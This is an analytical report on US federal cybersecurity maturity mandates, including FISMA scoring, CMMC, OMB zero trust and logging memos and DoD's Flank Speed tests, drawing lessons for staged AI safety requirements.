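# Phased Federal Cybersecurity Mandates and Their Lessons for Staged AI Safety Requirements

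## What a phased maturity mandate is

A phased maturity mandate is a binding government requirement that becomes stricter in announced steps and rates organizations against defined levels. Since 2011 the US government has issued a series of them to improve cybersecurity at its own agencies, at the cloud companies that hold agency data and at the contractors that supply the military. Some set fixed deadlines, while others require more of organizations that handle more sensitive information. Governments and AI developers now stage AI safety requirements in similar ways, with duties that begin on a set date or once a model reaches a set level of ability. Fifteen years of experience with the cybersecurity mandates is therefore relevant to designing the AI requirements.

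### The working parts

The smallest unit of a mandate is the control, a single required safeguard. NIST, the federal standards agency, uses the term for management, operational and technical safeguards alike. A typical control is multifactor login, where a user proves who they are with something besides a password. The details of a control matter more than its label. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required agencies to stop accepting text-message codes and push notifications from their own staff, because a fake login page can trick a person into handing those over. Agencies had to move to methods that resist such phishing, such as a physical identity card, so an agency could have had multifactor login for years and still failed this control.

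Someone then has to check that the control exists, and the cheapest option is for the organization to check itself. In a self-attestation, an organization signs a statement that it meets a requirement. The Defense Department (now called the Department of War) uses this method at the lowest level of its program for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A company that holds only basic non-public contract information checks itself against 15 requirements once a year and affirms the result in a government database, according to the department's *About CMMC*.

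In a third-party assessment, an accredited outside firm evaluates a company, which usually chooses and pays the firm. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for Congress, CMMC was to require such an assessment every three years, against 110 requirements, for companies with defense-related controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but unclassified material protected by law or policy. The department's cost estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. Each assessment covers a company's security only at the time of the test. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the program to focus less on these point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

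Few organizations meet every control on the day of the check, so most mandates include some version of a plan of action, a dated promise to fix what is missing. A contractor assessing itself at CMMC's second level may leave some requirements unmet if it closes them within 180 days. The department allows no such plans at the first level. An organization can have these plans and still lack working controls. According to an audit summary that Postal Times reposted, the Postal Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US Postal Service, had plans of action for every recommendation from the previous year's audit but had not finished the policies or put them into practice. It received a 2 out of 5.

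### Where the ladder came from

That five-point scale began as a way to judge software projects. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984, with Defense Department sponsorship, to improve the software the military depended on. Watts Humphrey, who came from IBM, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19* that when he arrived, the Air Force saw no use in the institute's work. In November 1986 the SEI and the Mitre Corporation began work on a method the government had requested for assessing its software contractors (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993, *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*).

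*Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out the original five levels. Organizations at the lowest level, "initial", improvise. "Repeatable" ones can deliver a kind of project they have done before but may fail at a new kind of product. "Defined" organizations have a process that people follow, "managed" ones measure it, and "optimized" ones use the measurements to improve it. Humphrey borrowed the logic from statistical control in factories. A group cannot make orderly progress until it does its work in roughly the same way each time. The order of the levels matters for the same reason, since an organization cannot usefully measure a process it has not defined.

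Humphrey reported preliminary tests on about 35 projects in ten organizations and concluded that the levels reasonably described where real software groups stood. The tests did not show that moving up the levels causes a group to write better software.

Humphrey also meant the framework to help software companies find their own weaknesses and to help the Defense Department evaluate those companies. An honest low score helps a company improve, but it may lose the company a contract when the Department is evaluating it. Humphrey saw a version of this problem inside companies, and warned that data on a process become less reliable once managers use them to judge people, a form of Goodhart's law. He drew a comparison to the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves.

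A second problem appeared within a few years. The SEI had released a short questionnaire in September 1987 as a simple tool for finding weak areas, but according to Paulk and colleagues, too many people mistook it for the model. The SEI released the fuller Capability Maturity Model in 1991 and revised it in 1993. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, reached version 1.1 in January 2002, according to the defense software journal CrossTalk (2002).

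### The FISMA ladder

Federal cybersecurity adopted the five-level scale. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor must evaluate the agency's security program every year. Inspectors general work inside their agencies but independently of agency managers. The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the scoring guide hosted by the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, links the scale to Carnegie Mellon's. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) considers security effective once it reaches Level 4.

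The guide has a row for each practice. Here is the general scale beside the row for phishing-resistant login by ordinary users, slightly simplified:

| Level | General meaning | Phishing-resistant login |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to problems as they arise | No plan |
| 2. Defined | Written policies, but not in consistent use | A plan, plus assessments of which systems need it |
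| 3. Consistently implemented | Policies in consistent use, without good measures of whether they work | In consistent use, in line with federal targets |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency gathers measures of effectiveness and acts on them | All ordinary users log in this way on the systems where it applies |
| 5. Optimized | Practices are routine and change with the threat | One agency-wide sign-on covers every system, with near real-time reporting |

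An agency can be at Level 2 on this row with only a plan and some risk assessments, so an attacker would see no difference until the agency reaches Level 3.

Agencies are spread across the middle of the scale. For fiscal year 2025, the inspector general of the government's personnel office rated it at Level 2 (OPM OIG, 2025). The housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG) rated that department at Level 3, with an average of 3.13 on the 20 core metrics used for every agency each year. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, reported Level 4.

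A single score can hide differences between domains, though. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration scored 5 for incident response, 3 in three other domains and 2 in the remaining six, including user account management. Those ten ratings average 2.6.

Inspectors general average the metric ratings, but they need not round the result to a whole level, and they may call a program effective below Level 4 if they can justify it. In 2025 OMB also ran a trial formula in the background, (2F + C)/3, where F is the maturity of "foundational" metrics such as device inventories and C is that of the remaining core metrics. F gets double weight because an agency cannot monitor equipment it has not listed, a dependency the ordinary average does not reflect. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the set of 20 core and five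 supplemental metrics carried over into 2026.

### Four ways to stage a requirement

The FISMA levels measure an agency's current maturity, but they don't set deadlines for advancing or specify whether every organization must reach the same level. Mandates set these requirements in four ways, sometimes in combination.

The simplest way to phase a mandate is by date. In January 2022, OMB gave agencies until September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet a set of goals for zero trust, a security design that verifies every user, device and request regardless of where on the network it originates. Earlier deadlines gave agencies 30 days to name someone to lead the work, 60 days to submit a plan and a year to drop rules that made staff change their passwords regularly, which had long been known to produce weaker passwords. Everyone can see whether a deadline has passed, but a fixed date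 doesn't account for how hard the work turns out to be.

CMMC stages its requirements by the sensitivity of the data a contractor handles. A contractor with basic contract information faces 15 requirements, one with controlled unclassified information (CUI) faces 110, and one with CUI from critical programs faces 134. The assessments also get stricter, from self-assessment to review by an outside firm to review by the Defense Department's own assessors. This system depends on correct data labels, and contractors have complained to the Pentagon that its CUI markings are inconsistent, SC Media reported.

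Staging by the size of the organization is rarer in this field. The 15 basic requirements apply to large corporations and small businesses alike, as GAO noted, and small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense supply base. PreVeil, which sells compliance products to small contractors and so has a stake in the answer, has proposed letting small firms assess themselves, with real penalties for false statements, while larger ones keep outside certification. The argument for this is that it would save small firms money, but a twenty-person machine shop may hold the same drawings as the large company it supplies.

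The last way to phase requirements is by the capability of the system itself. AI developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The cybersecurity mandates offer no good precedent for this. A Pentagon program office can decide how sensitive a contract's data will be before it asks for bids, but someone has to test an AI model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something.

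### Measuring the right thing

Any staged mandate needs a definition of progress. A process measure records what an organization has or does. CISA's *FY 2025 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), for instance, includes the number of systems an agency runs at high, moderate and low impact levels. That count is useful, but it doesn't show whether any of those systems is secure. An outcome measure tracks the harm or weakness itself, such as the number of breaches or the number of days a known flaw stays unpatched.

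The FISMA levels mostly measure process, even near the top. By the general definition, an agency reaches Level 4 by gathering measures of effectiveness and acting on them, even if the results are poor. OMB has pushed inspectors general to look beyond whether controls exist and to weigh security incidents and penetration tests, in which skilled testers try to break in. These tests come closer to measuring an outcome because they show whether the testers can get in. CISA ran a test of this kind on the NRC in fiscal year 2025, and the NRC reported no major security incidents that year. The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because the agency has only 15 reportable systems and an intruder may have gone unnoticed.

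The gap between process and outcome lets organizations cheat, or drift into something close to it. A parts maker might meet 100 of the 110 requirements for CUI. If it reports the missing ten, gets permission to put them in a plan of action and fixes them in time, its partial compliance is honest, because the government knows the company is less secure than it should be until the fixes are made.

The same company could instead declare that its ten problems are all on a group of old laptops, and that those laptops are outside the system under assessment, while its engineers still open the same drawings on them. This is checklist gaming, which means raising a score through choices of scope, wording or timing that leave security unchanged. Permanently moving the drawings off the laptops would also narrow the scope, but it would make the drawings safer, so a narrower scope isn't proof of gaming.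 Wording can change a score as much as scope can. Humphrey observed that a programmer's monthly output in lines of code could vary more than a hundredfold depending on what one chose to count.

Compliance theater is activity that produces evidence of compliance without reducing the risk. For example, the parts maker writes a policy for reviewing its security logs, and a manager signs a form every month to confirm the review, but nobody reads the logs. The people involved may not intend to deceive anyone, and may simply have come to think that completing the form is the job.

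To tell these apart, an assessor has to look at the machines and the people as well as the file, checking whether anything changed on the laptops when the score went up and whether the manager can describe something the log review caught. Humphrey's test was to see whether an organization dropped its procedures in a crisis. A later SEI questionnaire, which survives in adapted form as Rose-Hulman's *Software Process Maturity Questionnaire* (2005), used the same idea. Under its instructions, the answer is "No" if staff omit a practice when circumstances are difficult, even if they follow it most of the time, so an organization that honestly reports such lapses loses points.

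### The mandates

The main federal mandates since 2011 differ in whom they bind and especially in who checks compliance. Besides zero trust and CMMC, they include FedRAMP, the security authorization program for cloud services, and two OMB policies that CISA's scoring guide also draws on. One policy required agencies to keep better event logs, the records of network activity that investigators need after a break-in. The other required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, or promise to do so in a plan of action. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026) explains that CMMC was to arrive in four phases. The Department of War announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was halting the rollout before the second phase.

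| Date | Mandate | Who was bound | What was due | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | FedRAMP | Cloud companies serving federal agencies | A security authorization | Accredited outside firms, then government officials |
| 2014 | FISMA | Federal agencies | An independent evaluation every year | Inspectors general or outside auditors |
| 2016 | Contract security clauses | Federal contractors; defense contractors with CUI | 15 requirements for basic contract information; 110 for CUI | Mainly the contractors themselves |
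| August 2021 | Event logging (M-21-31) | Federal agencies | Rising levels of logging over two years | Agencies, with inspectors general reviewing part of it |
| January 2022 | Zero trust strategy (M-22-09) | Civilian agencies | Specific goals by September 30, 2024 | OMB and CISA, through agency plans |
| September 2022 | Software attestation (M-22-18) | Software suppliers to agencies | A signed statement on secure development, or a plan of action | The suppliers themselves |
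| November 2022 | Defense zero trust strategy | Military services and defense agencies | A "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027 | The Defense Department |
| November 10, 2025 | CMMC Phase 1 | Defense contractors | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | The contractors themselves |
| Planned for November 10, 2026; suspended July 13, 2026 | CMMC Phase 2 | Defense contractors with defense-related CUI | Outside certification at Level 2 | Accredited outside firms |

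## Zero trust and event logging deadlines for civilian agencies

In May 2021, after foreign hackers broke into SolarWinds, a company whose network software many agencies used, President Biden ordered federal agencies to improve their cybersecurity. OMB turned the order into two phased mandates for civilian agencies. In August 2021 it gave them two years to bring their event logs up to the top tier, and in January 2022 it gave them until the end of September 2024 to reach a set of zero trust goals. Only three of 23 large agencies reached the top logging tier on time, while the White House described every large agency as nearly finished with the basics of zero trust. These results were counted too differently to show which mandate worked better.

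### The zero trust tasks

In memo M-22-09, OMB grouped its zero trust goals under five pillars. Some tasks were due well before the general deadline.

| Pillar | Main goals | Tasks with earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Central accounts and phishing-resistant login for staff | Offer phishing-resistant login to the public on systems with multifactor login (January 2023) |
| Devices | A complete inventory of devices, with tools to detect and respond to attacks on them | None |
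| Networks | Encryption of internal web traffic and of the lookups that match web names to network addresses | Submit a plan for dividing the network into isolated parts (March 2022) |
| Applications | Rigorous testing, by outside firms as well as staff | Accept reports of security flaws from the public (September 2022); open one internal system to the internet (January 2023) |
| Data | Categories for sensitive data, monitoring of who opens it, and comprehensive logs | Draft first categories for sensitive documents (May 2022); reach the first logging tier (August 2022) |

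Under the identity pillar, agencies had to verify users' identities at the application instead of at the edge of the network. An employee could still sign in once and use many applications, but being on the agency's network was no longer a reason to trust anyone. Agencies also had to consider at least one fact about the device, such as whether its software was up to date, so a correct login from an unknown laptop might not be enough.

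Each agency had to pick at least one moderately sensitive system that staff could reach only from inside its network, and make it fully usable over the internet without a virtual private network. This was meant to force the agency to secure the system itself instead of relying on the defenses around its network. OMB suggested practicing on a less sensitive system first. This task is one of the easier ones to verify, because someone outside the agency can try to reach the login page.

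Other goals had no clear endpoint. Agencies had to "begin executing a plan" to break up their network perimeters and be "on a clear, shared path" toward better data protections. An agency can meet goals like these just by starting, so a high completion rate wouldn't necessarily mean that agencies had changed much.

OMB also told agencies to cover the first two years from their existing budgets or to apply to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for government IT projects. It asked for a new budget estimate only for fiscal year 2024.

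### CISA's four stages

The pillars come from CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which rates an agency's progress in each one. CISA issued the model in June 2021 and revised it in April 2023, according to the federal technology news site MeriTalk. The revised version has four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. Traditional agencies configure access by hand and rarely change the rules. Initial agencies have begun to automate. Advanced agencies have automated most of what they can and coordinate across the pillars, and Optimal agencies adjust access continuously as circumstances change.

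Login practices, for example, differ at each stage. A Traditional agency may still rely on passwords. An Initial agency uses multifactor login, an Advanced agency starts moving everyone to phishing-resistant methods, and an Optimal agency keeps rechecking users after they have logged in.

OMB borrowed the pillars of CISA's model for M-22-09 but didn't require agencies to reach a particular stage. It wanted a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity" and called the strategy a starting point. The memo's tasks correspond to different stages of the model. Phishing-resistant login for all staff belongs at Advanced, while beginning to isolate parts of the network belongs at Initial, a stage CISA didn't add until its 2023 revision, more than a year after OMB issued the memo. An agency could therefore finish every task in the memo and still be far from Optimal, and finishing them doesn't correspond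 to any one stage of the model.

### The completion figures of September 2024

A few weeks before the deadline, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, said at a conference in Washington that all 24 of the largest agencies were in the "high 90% range" for the basic elements of zero trust (FedScoop, *Federal CIO says agencies are nearing completion of zero-trust implementation*). Across the whole government, completion had risen from 81 to 87 percent. She also warned that zero trust was ongoing work that would need consistent funding.

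It is hard to tell what these percentages measured. MeriTalk noted that Martorana had not defined the goals behind them, and OMB did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. Neither outlet reported when completion had stood at 81 percent. If the 87 percent was a simple average over roughly 100 agencies, and the largest 24 averaged 97, then the smaller agencies averaged about 84. But the 87 percent could equally have been a share of tasks or an average weighted by agency size.

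The data most likely came from the agencies. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* describes how the White House tracked zero trust a year earlier. Chief information officers reported on a set of security metrics, and OMB gave points for each, up to a total of 100. CISA's monitoring tools filled in some answers automatically, but most of the data in the report came from agencies. One agency scored above 90 in fiscal year 2022, and 12 did in 2023. Another year of similar gains could have put all the large agencies in the high 90s. These scores may therefore be the source of Martorana's figures, though OMB did not confirm it. If they are, the percentages also covered general security work, such as how often an agency scanned its devices for flaws.

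Sean Connelly, who had led CISA's zero trust work before moving to the security company Zscaler, took the figures as a sign of momentum on identity and networks. He expected agencies with old systems to keep struggling. MeriTalk reported that he advised people who wanted to follow the government's progress to hear agency technology chiefs speak at public events. Such talks are a weak way to check a mandate this large. One former official put a single year's budget request for it at about $12 billion.

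### What the auditors found

No published audit tested Martorana's percentages. The closest is GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), which examined the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies nearly two years after the deadline. As of August 2026, five had fully addressed the guidance that GAO selected from OMB and NIST. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists them as Labor, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, Social Security and the General Services Administration.

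That headline is too strong, since GAO was judging the agencies' plans, not their defenses. The five agencies might have good plans and weak defenses, and some of the other 17 might be more secure than their paperwork suggests. Twenty of the 22 at least had a complete plan, and NASA had a partial one. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because, its officials told GAO, it was instead using CISA's model to track progress across its many component agencies.

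GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to identify more fully the "actors" in their systems, meaning the people and accounts that use them. A zero trust design has to verify every user, so the plan needs a full list of them. GAO also checked whether agencies had recorded the CISA maturity level of all their high-value and high-impact systems, the ones where a breach would do the most damage. Bracken reported that 13 agencies had done so, six had done so partially and three had not.

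Nine of the 22 agencies could not fully document how far they had implemented zero trust on their most important systems, so their 2024 completion rates probably came from a list of agency-wide tasks rather than a rating of each system. Finishing 97 percent of such a list takes real work, but the percentage doesn't show whether a particular system, such as the payroll database, still needs attention.

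GAO made 40 recommendations. Thirteen agencies agreed with theirs, and four neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things. Earlier, in November 2022, GAO (2022) found that the Secret Service had written a zero trust plan with four milestones before the federal guidance came out and had not updated it since. In another audit, GAO found that CISA's monitoring program generally met expectations for supporting zero trust, but that CISA had not completed key work on cloud inventories or on detecting attacks on individual devices.

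### The logging tiers

Event logs can show who logged in, from where, and what they opened or changed. OMB's logging memo, M-21-31, sorted types of log into tiers by how useful they were for detecting threats and directed agencies to start with the most useful. For each tier, it set out what to record, in what format and how long to keep it. The deadlines and results below come from GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), which covered 23 large civilian agencies. GAO left out the Defense Department, which was not subject to the logging memo and runs its own zero trust program.

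| Tier | What the agency had in place | Due | Agencies at this tier in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Some or all of the most critical logs missing | None | 17 |
| EL1, basic | All of the most critical logs | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| EL2, intermediate | Logs of high and intermediate criticality | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| EL3, advanced | Logs at every level of criticality | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

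The Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration reached EL3. At the final deadline, 17 agencies had not reached the tier due a year earlier. Ten agencies gave GAO no updated date for reaching EL3, and seven expected to reach it between fiscal years 2024 and 2026.

An agency reached a tier only when all its systems did, which made these results look worse than the underlying work. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98 percent of the EL1 requirements and was still at EL0. The 17 agencies at EL0 could therefore include some that had nearly reached EL1 and others that had barely started, and the tiers don't distinguish between them. The State Department, which detected the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service from its own logs, was one of the 17.

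### Why agencies missed the dates

Money and storage were the most common explanations, each cited by 17 agencies. Twelve mentioned gaps in their technology or the difficulty of getting logs out of complex older systems, and eight mentioned staffing. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and needed to collect 70 to comply. Another estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it got enough extra money for contractors. A third expected to have to triple the team that handled its logs.

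Officials also told GAO that two years was too short a time to secure funding for the people, licenses and tools they needed.

Agencies that miss a requirement have an obvious reason to blame money and deadlines, but the experiences of the three that met this one are consistent with that explanation. Two of them had a head start. Agriculture credited its earlier work to consolidate its security centers under a 2018 policy, and the Small Business Administration had begun to streamline its security services before the memo arrived. The National Science Foundation credited close work with its supplier of log-analysis software and better licenses. Three agencies are too few to prove much, but it is hard to find a large agency that began from nothing in August 2021 and finished on time.

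Agencies' compliance with the logging memo also matched poorly with their ratings for incident response, even though responders use those logs. In fiscal year 2022, inspectors general rated the 23 agencies' incident response on the five-level FISMA scale, and 15 received Level 4 or 5. Nine of those 15 were at EL0, the lowest logging tier, in August 2023, including the Justice Department, which had received Level 5.

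These ratings can all be accurate, because the inspectors general were judging a wider set of practices, including plans and procedures, a year earlier. But a reader would have thought Justice was in excellent shape from the FISMA ratings alone and failing from the logging tiers alone.

### Comparing the two results

The apparent contrast between agencies' success at zero trust ("all 24 in the high 90s") and their failure at logging ("three of 23") may come largely from scoring, because a completion percentage gives partial credit and the logging tiers did not. The agency that had finished 98 percent of EL1 would have been in the high 90s under a percentage score for that tier, but the government's official count recorded it at zero.

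A third requirement from the same period supports this reading. OMB asked agencies to put software that detects and responds to attacks on 80 percent of their devices by the end of September 2023. GAO found that by August, 16 of the 23 agencies had reported reaching that figure. If OMB had asked for every device, far fewer would surely have reported meeting the target, even with the same software installed.

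The zero trust percentages are also from September 2024, and the logging results are from August 2023, so agencies had an extra year to improve before the percentages were reported. GAO published definitions of the logging tiers and named the agencies at each one, while Martorana gave a range in a speech. Readers therefore know what GAO's count means and can dispute it, which they can't do with the percentages.

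The high percentages are also hard to reconcile with an overlap between the two mandates. M-22-09's data pillar required agencies to put in place the comprehensive logging described in M-21-31, so a full count of the zero trust goals would have included one that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a year before. There is little sign that those agencies caught up. GAO had recommended that 19 of them meet the logging requirements in full (the twentieth, the US Agency for International Development, already had the same recommendation from its own inspector general). As of May 2026, none of the 19 had given GAO enough evidence to close the recommendation. Some may have done the work but been slow to document it. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 2024 figures either counted partial progress on logging or left logging out of the "basic elements".

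OMB nonetheless reported that in fiscal year 2023 agencies got better at capturing, analyzing or storing logs, and that the logs themselves improved. GAO's tiers for the same summer are consistent with that, because an agency could go from 40 to 98 percent without leaving EL0. Tiers that don't reflect such a change are of little use for deciding which agencies need help.

### What became of the mandates

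OMB appears to have let the zero trust deadline pass without setting another. None of the memos on OMB's list from January 2025 to early July 2026 has zero trust in its title. However, inspectors general still score agencies on phishing-resistant login, GAO still audits them against the guidance, and CISA was still adding to its "Journey to Zero Trust" series in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption*).

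On May 22, 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded the logging mandate, M-21-31, and replaced it with a new memo, M-26-14. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that the old memo had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some of its requirements had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. His main example was the storage of vast amounts of data with no clear use, which largely concedes the agencies' complaint about storage. The change also suited the administration, which was revising Biden's cybersecurity policies and, according to CyberScoop, promoted the new memo as a way to cut red tape.

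Agencies must now be able to use their logs to watch for suspicious activity as it happens and to investigate break-ins afterward. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA's accompanying guidance addresses whether an agency can actually use its logs when an attack comes. The old rule required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a paper from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. The new minimum is 12 months, with the most recent six months immediately searchable.

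The deadlines run from the publication of CISA's guidance. A vendor's blog post, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), gives the publication date as August 20, 2026. Agencies' logging plans were due 90 days later, on November 18. The table shows the dates for the new maturity levels, with three of the five measures that OMB uses to set the levels.

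| Level | Due | Devices and software in the inventory | Share of the inventory with usable logs | How long logs last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | December 18, 2026 | 70% | 50% | 6 months |
| 2. Intermediate | February 16, 2027 | 80% | 80% | 12 months |
| 3. Advanced | July 6, 2027 | 90% | 90% | 12 months, 3 of them searchable |
| 4. Optimal | No date | 95% | 95% | 12 months, 6 of them searchable |

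The new scoring fixes the worst feature of the old by having agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98 percent finished will look different from one that has hardly begun. Each system's rating still depends on its weakest measure, so a system with excellent encryption and almost no logs can't get a good score.

Some of the details are less convincing. The second percentage in each row is a share of the inventory, which can be incomplete. A system at Level 1 could have 70 percent of its equipment on the list and usable logs for half of that, leaving 65 percent without them. At Level 3 the equivalent gap is 19 percent. An agency can also raise its logging coverage by leaving devices that are hard to log off the list, at least until the omission shows up in the inventory measure. The retention rules are also inconsistent. Six months of searchable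 logs is supposed to be the minimum for everyone, but the maturity table requires six months only at Level 4, which no agency has to reach.

Agencies that said two years was too short to find the money now have 320 days to reach Level 3, although many are building on earlier work and have less data to store. CISA must review its guidance at least once a year, and each time it publishes an update, agencies have 60 days to reach Level 2 again and 120 days to reach Level 3. The guidance is to explain how agencies can assess themselves, so the first results, due on December 18, 2026, will again depend heavily on what agencies report about their own systems.

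## Zero trust in the Defense Department, tested by simulated attack

The Defense Department (DoD) published its own zero trust strategy in November 2022, giving the military services and defense agencies until September 30, 2027, to complete 91 activities. DoD has had testers attack some of its systems to see whether the new defenses work. The best-known target, a Navy cloud service called Flank Speed, earned a nearly perfect score in 2024. But the Navy published little beyond the score, and Flank Speed was easier to secure than most of the department's systems.

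### The target level

In its zero trust strategy, DoD (2022) wrote that attackers from China and elsewhere often got past the defenses around the department's networks and could then "roam freely" inside. The department told staff to presume a breach and limit how much an intruder could reach.

The strategy has seven pillars, which DoD's roadmap divides into 45 capabilities and 152 activities. The 91 activities due in 2027 make up the "target level", the minimum for the whole department. The other 61 belong to an "advanced level" that only a limited number of systems must reach during the period of the strategy. MeriTalk reported in 2022 that officials saw no need to require the whole department to go beyond the target level. Most of the department therefore has no deadline for the advanced activities.

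Randy Resnick, who ran the department's zero trust office, described the target level as "containing, slowing down, or stopping the adversary". But a component (DoD's word for a service, agency or command) reaches that level by finishing the 91 activities, which may or may not produce that outcome. A simulated attack is one of the few ways to test whether they do.

Components can choose their own technology if they can prove that it delivers the required results. They can prove this to either the zero trust office or the official who authorizes the system to operate, who usually works for the same component. If a system is too old to comply, its owner can request a waiver each year. The zero trust office can redefine the target level as threats change.

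### What counts as finishing an activity

Activity 1.3.1 covers multifactor login. In a later revision of the list, DoD gave it five outcomes and a desired end state. The component should identify its critical applications, and all of them should use multifactor login through an identity provider, a central service that verifies users' identities for applications.

The list doesn't specify what evidence would prove any of these outcomes. The table simplifies each outcome and pairs it with examples of what a reviewer could ask for and what a tester could try.

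| Outcome on DoD's list | What a reviewer could ask for | What a tester could try |
|---|---|---|
| Critical applications use the identity provider and multifactor login | The list of critical applications and their login settings | Log in with only a stolen password |
| The identity provider accepts DoD smart cards or equivalents | The provider's settings | Use a card that DoD has canceled |
| Critical services rely on DoD-approved digital certificates | A list of the certificates in use | Present a certificate from an unapproved issuer |
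| Staff use approved hardware tokens where needed | Records of who holds which token | Trick a user into typing a token's code into a fake login page |
| Low-risk resources may use authenticator apps | A list of those resources | Use an app login to reach something more sensitive |

The reviewer's evidence for the first outcome depends on the component's own list of critical applications, so the component could game the checklist by omitting a problematic old application.

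DoD accepts tokens that display one-time codes, which are as easy to phish as the text-message codes that M-22-09 banned for civilian staff. A component could therefore complete the activity honestly and still be vulnerable to phishing.

Other activities leave more to the component's judgment. One requires "all possible applications" to give administrators special privileges only when they need them, and the component decides which applications are possible. Many activities also build on earlier ones. For instance, the rules for who may open what depend on an inventory of users, so an account missing from the inventory can cause trouble long after someone has marked the inventory complete.

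### The Flank Speed tests

Flank Speed is the Navy's version of Microsoft 365 and Microsoft's Azure cloud for unclassified work. The Navy launched it in 2021, when the pandemic had sent much of its staff home, and built it in a new environment instead of modernizing its old collaboration system. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*, the Navy had moved some people to an earlier cloud, Cloud 42, but then abandoned it.

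The zero trust office sponsored two "purple team" tests of Flank Speed. In a traditional exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team defends, and they work separately. A purple team combines the two. In the Air Force's zero trust assessments, according to a 16th Air Force flyer, the attackers and defenders stay in constant contact, work together to fix any problem they find, and immediately rerun the attack to check the fix.

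PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for Flank Speed, described both tests in an announcement. The first, in summer 2023, covered the 91 target activities. The second, in spring 2024, covered all 152 and took two months of preparation and a month of testing. Two Army organizations and the research nonprofit Mitre took part, as did several Navy commands, PEO Digital itself and Microsoft. They combined penetration testing with "service demonstrations", which presumably meant showing that a feature worked without attacking it. Flank Speed received credit for all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

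The announcement leaves out which activity Flank Speed missed and any score for the 2023 test. It also doesn't separate the activities that testers attacked from those they only saw demonstrated. The score is strong evidence if they attacked 140 of the 152, but it is closer to the result of a careful inspection if they attacked 40 and watched demonstrations of the rest. The Navy doesn't appear to have published a full report.

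Some secrecy is reasonable, because describing the simulated attacks that worked would help real attackers. But disclosing how many activities were tested by simulated attack probably would not.

Resnick said the result demonstrated that zero trust defenses "work very effectively" against the latest attacks. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether he is right. Microsoft (2025), whose products were being tested, called the testing "vigorous" in a blog post and repeated the result of 91 out of 91.

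### What an attack can show

A simulated attack can expose gaps between controls that a checklist misses because it covers them one at a time. A base might have a user inventory, multifactor login and a system that collects logs, each with enough evidence for a reviewer to approve it. A tester could still find an old account, created for a backup program, that was never inventoried and needs only a password, then log in and copy some files. The logging system would record everything but send the alert to a mailbox that nobody has opened since a sergeant transferred out.

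Simulated attacks can also measure outcomes, such as how long the defenders took to notice the intruder and how many systems the intruder reached. These measures correspond closely to Resnick's idea of containing, slowing or stopping an adversary. The Navy instead reported the Flank Speed results as a checklist score, counting the activities completed.

Purple teams are good at getting problems fixed but less useful for measuring security. The defenders know an attack is coming, so the exercise can't show whether they would notice an unexpected intruder. Fixing problems during the test helps the system's users, but the final score may then describe the repaired system and reveal less about similar systems that nobody has tested. PEO Digital didn't say whether the Flank Speed team made fixes before the final count.

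Even a well-designed simulated attack can prove only that a system has a weakness, not that it has none. Testers with limited time may miss a way in that other attackers could find, especially a foreign intelligence service that can keep trying for years.

### How far the result reaches

Flank Speed had several advantages over the rest of the department because it was new, unclassified and built mainly on one company's products. DoD (2022), the department's roadmap, had predicted that new cloud environments would reach zero trust sooner than existing networks. The Navy had yet to bring zero trust to its classified networks or most of its ships, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2023*. The Flank Speed score is good evidence that a large organization can complete DoD's list under favorable conditions, but not that it can do so on older networks, such as a twenty-year-old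 one on a destroyer.

Testing everything the same way would be slow. DoD's components produced 45 zero trust plans. If one team spent a month testing a single system from each plan, it would need almost four years, not counting preparation. Most components have many systems, so someone has to choose which ones to test, and a component that wants a good result has a reason to volunteer its newest systems.

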